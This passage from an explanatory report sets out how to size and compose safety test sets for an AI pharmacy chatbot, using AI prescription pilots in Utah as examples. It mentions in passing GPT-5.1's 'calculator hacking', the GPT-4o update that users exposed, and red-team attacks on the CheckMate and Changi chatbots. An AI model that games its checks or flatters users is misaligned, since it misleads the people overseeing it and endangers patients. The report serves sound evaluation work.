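An error-free first stage would therefore be weak evidence that errors are rare. A system that made a mistake with one patient in 100 would have more than a one-in-three chance of getting through that stage without one. The first stage protects patients mainly because a physician can stop a bad prescription. In the second stage, a patient may already have started the treatment when the physician finds the mistake.

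The bounds apply only to the system's own decisions. If the physician corrects a prescription in the first stage, the pilot has to record what the system originally proposed and count it as an error. Otherwise the records would contain 100 good prescriptions even if the system had got ten wrong.

The bounds also apply only to patients like the first 500 and to drugs on the list. Some common acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy. Suppose one of them is on the list and one patient in 50 is pregnant. About ten of the first 500 patients would then be pregnant, and ten correct decisions would give an upper bound of about 26% for that group. The pilot would therefore establish little about pregnant patients, despite the overall bound of 0.6%. Nolla could test many simulated pregnant patients before the pilot, then check whether real patients described their pregnancies in the same way.

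If the company replaced the language model after 300 patients, the earlier decisions would be evidence about a different system. Only the remaining 200 patients would count towards the new system's bound, which would be 1.5% instead of 0.6%. A developer that wants to keep to a timetable based on patient numbers therefore has a reason not to change the system during the pilot, even to improve it.

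An advantage of the weekly sample over a fixed test set is that its composition changes automatically as new kinds of patient arrive. But a small sample is slow to reveal a sudden fault. If the physician checked 20 decisions a week and the error rate jumped to 5%, the first week's sample would have a 36% chance of containing no errors. Briefly reviewing all decisions after each change to the system would find such a fault sooner. The physician could also check every prescription for patients in small, high-risk groups, as long as the company kept those results separate from the random sample.

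These calculations assume that the physician recognises every error. A physician who sees only the information the system collected may miss the same things the system missed, such as a pregnancy it never asked about. IMDA warns that people who review a large volume of AI output can become tired or trust it too much. To check for this, the pilot could add a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the physician's queue, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching patients, and count how many the physician rejects.

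### When to test again, and with which tests

Under IMDA's guidance, the choice of tests depends on why developers are retesting. At a scheduled review, they rerun a small selection of the original tests. When user feedback reveals a subject that the tests missed, they update the test set. After a significant change to the application, they repeat the same tests to check whether the change affected its safety.

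The advice on user feedback would have helped with Bing and GPT-4o, where users exposed gaps in the tests. The pharmacy chain would still need to review random conversations to find failures that customers do not notice.

The advice on significant changes is incomplete. IMDA's examples include a new language model, new features and new ways of interacting with the application. Repeating the old tests is right for a new language model, since it can reveal whether something that worked has broken. But if the pharmacy's chatbot starts accepting photographs, the chain would also need to write new tests.

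A new model may make new kinds of mistakes even when nothing else changes, as GPT-5.1 did with calculator hacking. The chain should therefore replay recent conversations as well as repeat the fixed tests.

Rerunning a small selection of old tests is also a weak scheduled review if customers' questions have changed with the season. IMDA recommends more frequent reviews, and possibly new tests, where safety depends on recent information such as clinical guidance. The chain should apply this to medicine leaflets, because if a manufacturer lowers the maximum dose, a test item that still uses the old dose will mark the correct answer as wrong and the dangerous one as right.

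OpenAI advises developers to test after every change, look for new cases in their logs and keep expanding the set. This keeps the set current, but the pharmacy chain would have to run the new items on the previous version too before comparing scores.

OpenAI also suggests that once a set of tests measures performance consistently, developers should use its data to improve the application. Its guide mentions reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The guide's example of a summarising tool includes a held-out set of 1,000 transcripts, which the developer would have to keep out of that training.

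The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers publish some of their test prompts and keep the rest hidden. Published prompts may end up in the training data of future models, but outsiders cannot judge the quality of the tests without seeing any prompts.

In its November 2026 guidance on safety evaluations, Anthropic explains that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. A pharmacy chain that announces a safer chatbot should therefore state which tests it used and whether they have changed since the previous version.

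### The evidence behind the advice

IMDA based its Kit mainly on practical experience. It drew on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, in which more than 30 companies helped test real applications, and on workshops and a consultation with feedback from more than 60 companies. The pilot's report describes 17 applications.

The testing company Advai tested CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks suspicious messages on WhatsApp. It began with public collections of attacks, including 300 items from one and 100 from another. People then wrote 386 more specifically for CheckMate, using tactics such as altered content and subtle imitations of scams. IMDA concludes that these tailored attacks were essential for finding weaknesses specific to the service. This fits with the experiments in which familiar public prompts poorly represented what users or attackers might type. However, IMDA's summary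 does not give the number of failures found with each collection, so a developer cannot use it to decide how to divide a testing budget.

The testing company Prism Eval attacked a Changi Airport chatbot that answers travellers' questions, using an automated system that revised its attacks in response to the chatbot's replies. IMDA's account recommends adding more attack techniques specific to the chatbot's setting in future, which would require someone to consider what an attacker would want from an airport chatbot.

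A separate exercise supports testing ordinary requests as well as attacks. In late 2024, IMDA and the organisation Humane Intelligence brought together experts from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in language models. They found that biased answers were not uncommon in everyday use. Gender bias was the most common kind, often in situations involving women and caregiving. A test set containing only attempts to provoke bias might not have shown how easily it appeared without provocation.

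The Frontier Model Forum's advice comes from interviews and workshops with experts at its member companies, and Anthropic's November guidance comes from its own experience. OpenAI illustrates its guide with invented examples, such as a shop's customer service system. One example sets a target of more than 70% positive user ratings, alongside measures of accuracy. The GPT-4o update is a reason for developers to be wary of using such ratings as evidence of safety.

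These documents share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. IMDA's advice on test sets draws partly on work by Anthropic, and both Anthropic and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum. If these companies all overlooked the same kind of failure, it could be missing from their guidance too.

In its guidance for wellbeing research, Anthropic asks evaluators to cite the evidence for what they measure and to point out gaps in it. The same standard would be useful for advice about test sets. IMDA's minimum of 30 to 50 prompts, for example, is based on "good practice" and not on a study of how many failures sets of different sizes find. To run such a study, researchers could build several test sets for one application before its release, each with the same budget but a different composition. They would then take the failures found in the first months of use and count how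 many each set had caught in advance.

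## A worked plan for one product at prototype, pilot and production

IMDA's minimum of 30 to 50 prompts gives the pharmacy chain a starting point, but the chain still has to choose which kinds of test to run, how many of each, and which results would stop a release. The table shows one possible plan, and all its figures are illustrative. A severe failure is a reply that could put a customer in hospital, such as advice to double a dose. Other failures break a rule but are less dangerous, such as helping someone get an acne cream without a prescription.

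| | Prototype gate | Pilot gate | Production gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the chatbot safe enough to try with a few monitored customers? | Is it safe enough for the public? | Is the new version about as safe as the current one? |
| Items and shares | 40% listed harms, 25% everyday questions, 20% attacks, 15% harmless requests that look risky | 50% random pilot conversations, 20% extra long or new kinds of conversation, 20% attacks, 10% regression tests | 80% recent real conversations, 10% new attacks, 10% regression tests |
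| Number of tests | 600 | 4,000 | 12,500 |
| Pass rule | No severe failure on 150 held-out tests; needless refusals below 10% | No severe failure in the random conversations or regression tests; overall failure rate below 1%, including the margin of error | No severe failure in the regression tests; overall failure rate up by less than 0.2 percentage points, including the margin of error |
| Run again | Tests of faults fixed during development | Tests of faults fixed in the prototype | The whole regression set |
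| New | Everything | Pilot conversations and attacks | A quarter of the real conversations each month; attacks on the new version |

### Prototype: tests written from a list of harms

Before the pilot, the chain has no conversations to sample. OpenAI's *Eval-Driven System Design*, a guide to taking a system from prototype to production, describes the lack of clean, labelled data as a serious problem for almost every new project. The chain's pharmacists therefore list 24 ways the chatbot could injure someone and write ten tests for each, half of them long conversations. These 240 tests get the largest share because any fault on the list could hurt a pilot customer.

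The 150 everyday questions test whether the chatbot can do its job. The 120 attacks cover 60 tactics with two variants each, because trying a new tactic reveals more problems than rewording an old one. The other 90 tests catch needless refusals. The 10% limit on refusals is loose because a pilot customer who gets no answer can ask a pharmacist.

GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes how the company tested a language model that helps find passwords and keys left in computer code. It recommends using invented examples to fill gaps, but not to replace data that resemble production. At this gate the chain has only invented examples, so it can't use the results to make claims about failure rates in use. Even for a harm on the list, a chatbot that passes all ten tests could fail up to 26% of similar ones.

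Passing the tests shows that the chatbot probably has no common, dangerous fault of the kinds the pharmacists thought of. That is enough for a pilot in which a pharmacist can step in. The pharmacists hide 150 of the tests, a quarter of each kind, from the developers. If the chatbot severely fails one of these hidden tests, the developers fix the fault and the pharmacists write 150 new ones.

### Pilot: what 2,000 conversations can show

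Suppose the pilot produces 10,000 conversations and pharmacists grade a random 2,000. If they find no severe failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/2,000, or 0.15%, on the severe failure rate. That allows about 1,500 severe failures in a million conversations, which is roughly the chatbot's first year of public use. A chatbot with 100 severe failures per million would have an 82% chance of showing none in the sample. Lowering the bound to 100 per million would take 30,000 graded conversations with no severe failures.

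The sample is even less informative about rarer kinds of conversation. If 8% of pilot conversations are long and 0.2% are attempts to get around the rules, the sample contains about 160 long conversations and four attempts. If neither group has any failures, the upper bounds on the failure rate are 1.9% for long conversations and 53% for attempts.

The rest of the pilot set fills these gaps. Pharmacists grade another 600 long conversations from the pilot's records and 200 tests of kinds nobody had planned for. To find these kinds, they sort the 2,000 random conversations into strata and mark any that don't fit as "other". They would easily notice twenty photographs of pill packets, but a group that makes up 0.1% of conversations would appear only about twice and would have a 14% chance of not appearing at all. The pharmacists should make a group into a new stratum if the product seems to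 fail more often in it than in the rest, or if a failure in it could be severe.

The 800 attacks include every attack customers tried in the pilot, plus variants, but most come from testers the chain hires. The pilot can't show how often the public will attack the chatbot, so the chain calculates the overall failure rate twice, assuming first that attacks make up 2% of use and then 4%. With the failure rates in the running example, the estimates would be about 0.45% and 0.65%, both still below 1% after adding the margin of error. Hired testers may succeed more or less often than customers, so the chain should replace their success rate with the rate from real attempts after launch.

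### Production: replacing tests in whole batches

After launch, the main set consists of 10,000 real conversations in four batches of 2,500. Each month the chain replaces the oldest batch with recent conversations, so the set reflects seasonal changes and no conversation stays longer than four months. To test each new version of the chatbot, the chain has both the new and current versions write a new reply to the customer's last message in every conversation.

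Developers will want to read the failures, but once they use a batch for fixes, all 2,500 of its conversations should leave the set, including those the chatbot passed. Suppose the chatbot fails 186 of the 10,000 conversations and the chain replaces only those. If the chatbot always handled a given conversation the same way, the remaining 9,814 would contain no failures, and an unchanged chatbot would appear almost perfect on the next run. The failed conversations can join the regression set, and a new random batch keeps the estimate unbiased.

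The chain reports the regression results separately because adding 1,250 passes to the 10,000 real conversations would lower the combined failure rate by a ninth without making the chatbot safer. The regression set will keep growing, but the chain can slow its growth by keeping a few varied tests of each fault and removing near-copies.

### Dividing 10,000 tests among the strata

The simplest way to divide the 10,000 conversations is by share of use. This gives 9,000 tests to single questions, nearly all of which the chatbot will pass. Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, produces a more precise estimate of the overall failure rate from the same number of tests. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, give the rule for evaluating models:

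tests in a stratum ∝ share of use × standard deviation

For pass-or-fail results, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the stratum's failure rate. A common stratum needs more tests because an error in its rate has a larger effect on the total. A stratum with a higher failure rate, up to 50%, needs more because its results are harder to predict.

| Kind of conversation | Share of use | Standard deviation | Share × deviation | Tests by this rule | Tests by use alone |
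|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 90% | 0.032 | 0.0284 | 6,200 (62%) | 9,000 (90%) |
| Long conversations | 8% | 0.140 | 0.0112 | 2,500 (25%) | 800 (8%) |
| Attempts to get around the rules | 2% | 0.300 | 0.0060 | 1,300 (13%) | 200 (2%) |

The standard error of the weighted overall estimate is:

√(sum of (share × deviation)² / tests in the stratum)

This comes to about 0.046 percentage points with Neyman allocation and 0.065 with allocation by use. The chain would need about 20,500 tests to reach 0.046 with allocation by use. An equal split among the three strata would give 0.054, which is better than allocation by use, and would be much easier to explain.

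**When the failure rates are uncertain.** The rule requires the failure rates that the tests are supposed to measure, so the chain has to start with estimates. If the chain first tried 50 single questions, it would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures. If it saw none, the estimated standard deviation would be zero, and the rule would assign no further tests to single questions, which make up 90% of the chatbot's use. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work by Cai and Rafi showing that estimates from a small first sample can make the rule less efficient than an equal split.

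Morikawa and colleagues avoid this by treating each stratum's standard deviation as uncertain and updating it after every test. In a trial on real online comments, their method reduced the mean squared error by roughly 7% to 14% compared with equal allocation. Simpler versions of the rule could do more than ten times worse when the first sample was small. The chain does not need their algorithm and could instead start with equal numbers, move towards the rule as results arrive, and never give a stratum fewer than 500 tests.

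A confident automated grader can cause the same trouble. If the chain used its grader's predictions to form strata, a group with a predicted failure rate of 0.01% would get one-thirtieth as many tests per conversation as the attacks. Most of the failures that the grader overlooks would be in that group. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a language model helps choose which answers people label. In its experiments, Neyman allocation needed more labels as the model became more accurate, because it rarely checked answers the model was confident about. The paper's own method checks an answer more often when the result could be much worse than predicted.

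**Severity should sometimes override the rule.** Neyman allocation treats all failures as equally bad. Suppose that users report an overdose in one conversation in 10,000 and the chatbot mishandles 1% of those conversations. The rule would assign about two of the 10,000 tests to overdoses, which is clearly too few when a single bad answer could kill someone.

The chain could multiply each stratum's share by a severity score. Counting an overdose failure as 100 times as bad as an ordinary one would raise the number of tests to about 210. Garcia-Lorite and Merino use similar scores to calculate an expected loss, multiplying each outcome's probability by its score. But pharmacists may disagree about whether an overdose should score 100 or 1,000. It is easier for them to decide what failure rate they would tolerate and calculate the number of tests from that. To put the upper bound on the failure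 rate at 1%, the chatbot has to pass 300 overdose tests without a failure. At a million conversations a year, customers report only about eight overdoses a month, so pharmacists would have to write most of the tests.

### Setting pass rules

A pass rule has to balance preventing harm against answering questions. GitHub wanted fewer false alarms, but a system that dismissed too many alerts would miss real leaks. So GitHub limited how many more leaks the system could miss and picked the version that cut false alarms most within that limit. Similarly, the pharmacy chain can pick the version with the fewest needless refusals among those that meet its safety rules.

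Retries need a stricter rule, because each attempt gives an unsafe chatbot another chance to pass. To keep its confidence at 95% however often it tries, the chain can allow a 2.5% chance of a false pass on the first attempt and halve that on each later one. For an upper bound of 0.15%, it would then need about 2,460 clean conversations on the first attempt, 2,920 on the second and 3,380 on the third.

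At the production gate, the chain has to allow some increase in the failure rate, because a test of any size has a margin of error. With 10,000 tests, an equally safe new version would pass the 0.2-point rule about 93% of the time under Neyman allocation and about 70% of the time under allocation by use, if the two versions' failures were independent. A limit of 0.1 points would be safer for customers, but an equally safe version would fail it more than half the time. That limit would be practical with 40,000 tests.

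An increase of 0.2 percentage points would still mean 2,000 more failures in a million conversations. To catch a gradual decline, the chain should also compare each version with the one it launched, and it should check each stratum separately.

Zhou and colleagues' method allows three verdicts on a new version (better, worse, or unchanged within a set tolerance) and lets people stop grading as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With an ordinary test at the 5% level, checking the results at five evenly spaced points raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. Their method instead works like a series of bets against a hypothesis, such as "the new version is no better". An imaginary bettor starts with 1 unit, and the method rejects the hypothesis only if that grows to 40, which keeps the chance of a wrong verdict at or below 5% whenever grading stops. Zhou and colleagues tested the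 method on the accuracy of answers to questions, so it remains uncertain how much grading it would save for rare safety failures.

### Pass rules in Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has set numerical pass rules for Legion, a company whose AI system renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and they must agree with the system on more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions have gone out, and must agree on more than 99%. Reviews then continue on monthly random samples.

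The first rule allows four disagreements. If physicians would disagree with a system 2% of the time, it has about a 44% chance of passing, so the later review of 1,000 requests is an important second check.

The definition of agreement can matter more than the pass mark. Doctronic, another company in Utah, has a system that renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

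The second figure could not be lower than the first, because the second physicians reviewed only cases that the first physicians had not approved. A fair check would also send them some approved cases without revealing the first verdict. The pharmacy chain should decide before the pilot how it will settle disagreements between pharmacists, and have a second pharmacist regrade a random sample of both passes and failures.

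The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, also sorts the reported disagreements by risk, from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". It describes weaknesses found by a red team separately from the likely harm to typical users, just as the chain's plan separates attacks from random conversations.

### When to start a new round

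GitHub reruns its tests after any meaningful change to the model, its instructions, the way the system prepares inputs, or the surrounding program. It changes one major thing at a time and records the version of each part, so it can tell which change made the results better or worse. The chain also needs new tests when its customers change. The table lists seven triggers.

| Trigger | Run again | Add |
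|---|---|---|
| New language model | The full production set | New attacks and an open-ended review of replayed conversations |
| Rewritten instructions | The full production set | Tests of whatever the rewrite should change |
| New tool, such as a stock checker | Regression set and real conversations | Tests of when the chatbot uses the tool and what it sends to it |
| New language | Regression set, in translation | Questions and attacks written by native speakers |
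| New group of users, such as care-home staff | Regression set | A small pilot with that group |
| Severe incident | Regression set | Varied tests of the fault behind the incident |
| Shift in use | Real conversations, with updated shares | A fresh sample, with more from the strata that grew |

The tests for a new tool follow OpenAI's advice to check separately whether a system selects the right tool and whether it gives that tool the right information. For example, the pharmacy's chatbot might correctly decide to look up a leaflet, but search for the adult version when the customer asked about a child.

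A shift in use happens without any decision by the chain, so it has to measure it. One measure is the total variation distance, which Garcia-Lorite and Merino use to compare a model's answers under different conditions. It also works for comparing the mix of conversations in two periods:

distance = ½ × sum of |current share − baseline share|

The distance is 0 if the mix is unchanged and 1 if the two periods share no kinds of conversation. The table compares two possible months with the baseline. The predicted failure rate is what the overall rate would be if each stratum's rate stayed the same.

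| | Baseline | Month A | Month B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 90% | 84% | 96% |
| Long conversations | 8% | 12% | 3% |
| Attempts to get around the rules | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Distance from baseline | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Predicted failure rate | 0.45% | 0.72% | 0.26% |

Both months are equally far from the baseline, but only Month A is more dangerous. A small distance can also hide a large increase in risk. If attempts to get around the rules rose from 0.2% of conversations to 2%, and single questions fell by the same amount, the distance would be only 0.018, but the predicted failure rate would rise by two-thirds.

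The chain should therefore start a new round if the distance exceeds 0.03 or the predicted failure rate rises by more than 0.1 percentage points. If it sorts 2,000 randomly chosen conversations each month and compares them with a baseline sample of the same size, it would cross one of these limits in about 2% of months even if the mix hadn't changed. Comparing each month with the previous one would catch sudden changes, and using a fixed baseline would catch slow ones. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest both kinds of comparison for a model's answers.

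The distance only measures shifts between categories. If questions about colds replace questions about hay fever, it stays at zero because both count as single questions. To detect that change, the chain can apply the same formula to subjects. It should also read the conversations in the "other" category, since a new kind of use will appear there first.

### Cost, privacy and moving standards

**Grading time.** Suppose a pharmacist needs two minutes to grade a single question or an attack and eight minutes for a long conversation. Grading one version on the 10,000 tests would take about 580 hours. Morikawa and colleagues give a version of the rule that divides each stratum's allocation by the square root of the cost per test, which here is the grading time. Using it would reduce the long conversations' share from 25% to 14% and the work to about 470 hours. The standard error would rise only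 from 0.046 to 0.048 percentage points.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a weaker model's uncertainty to choose which questions to test a stronger model on. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, they report needing 22.9% fewer labelled answers on average for the same precision. Their tests were mostly academic questions, which models get wrong far more often than the pharmacy's chatbot fails, so the chain should not count on the same reduction.

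Automated grading would save more time. GitHub uses a language model to handle clear, low-risk cases and sends uncertain, disputed or high-impact ones to people, who also check a sample of the model's high-confidence cases. The chain could reserve its pharmacists for similar cases, but it would have to include the automated grader's errors in its margin.

Customers' behaviour is easy to record but a poor substitute for grading answers. GitHub found that developers might close a security alert because it was false, because they had replaced the exposed password, or because they accepted the risk. Similarly, a pharmacy customer who stops asking questions may have received a good answer or given up.

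**Privacy.** The chain needs conversations about people's illnesses for its tests, but it may have no right to keep them for years. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), for example, requires Doctronic to explain how it will use and share a patient's data before its AI system proceeds with a renewal request. Doctronic must also remove identifying details from the sample cases it sends the state. It may not sell the data or use it for advertising, even after removing names.

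Replacing batches monthly helps here, because the chain can delete each batch when it leaves the set. Regression tests have to last longer, but they don't need to be real conversations. Pharmacists can write a new conversation with the same fault and an invented customer, check that the old version of the product fails it, and delete the original conversation.

A chain that keeps changing its tests could choose easier ones after a bad result. Random sampling removes much of that freedom, because staff don't pick the conversations. The chain should also set its definition of a severe failure, its strata and its pass rules before each round. When it changes the tests, it should run the current version of the product on the new tests too.

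The review rules can change as well as the tests. Doctronic's agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes out, and every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it goes out. But Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in the second phase. The state can approve changes to the agreement in writing, so this change could be legitimate, but it would make the results much weaker. With no errors and one decision per patient, reviewing 1,000 decisions gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the error rate, while reviewing 100 gives 3%. If the pharmacy chain reduces its own reviews, it should publish the new bound along with the new rule.
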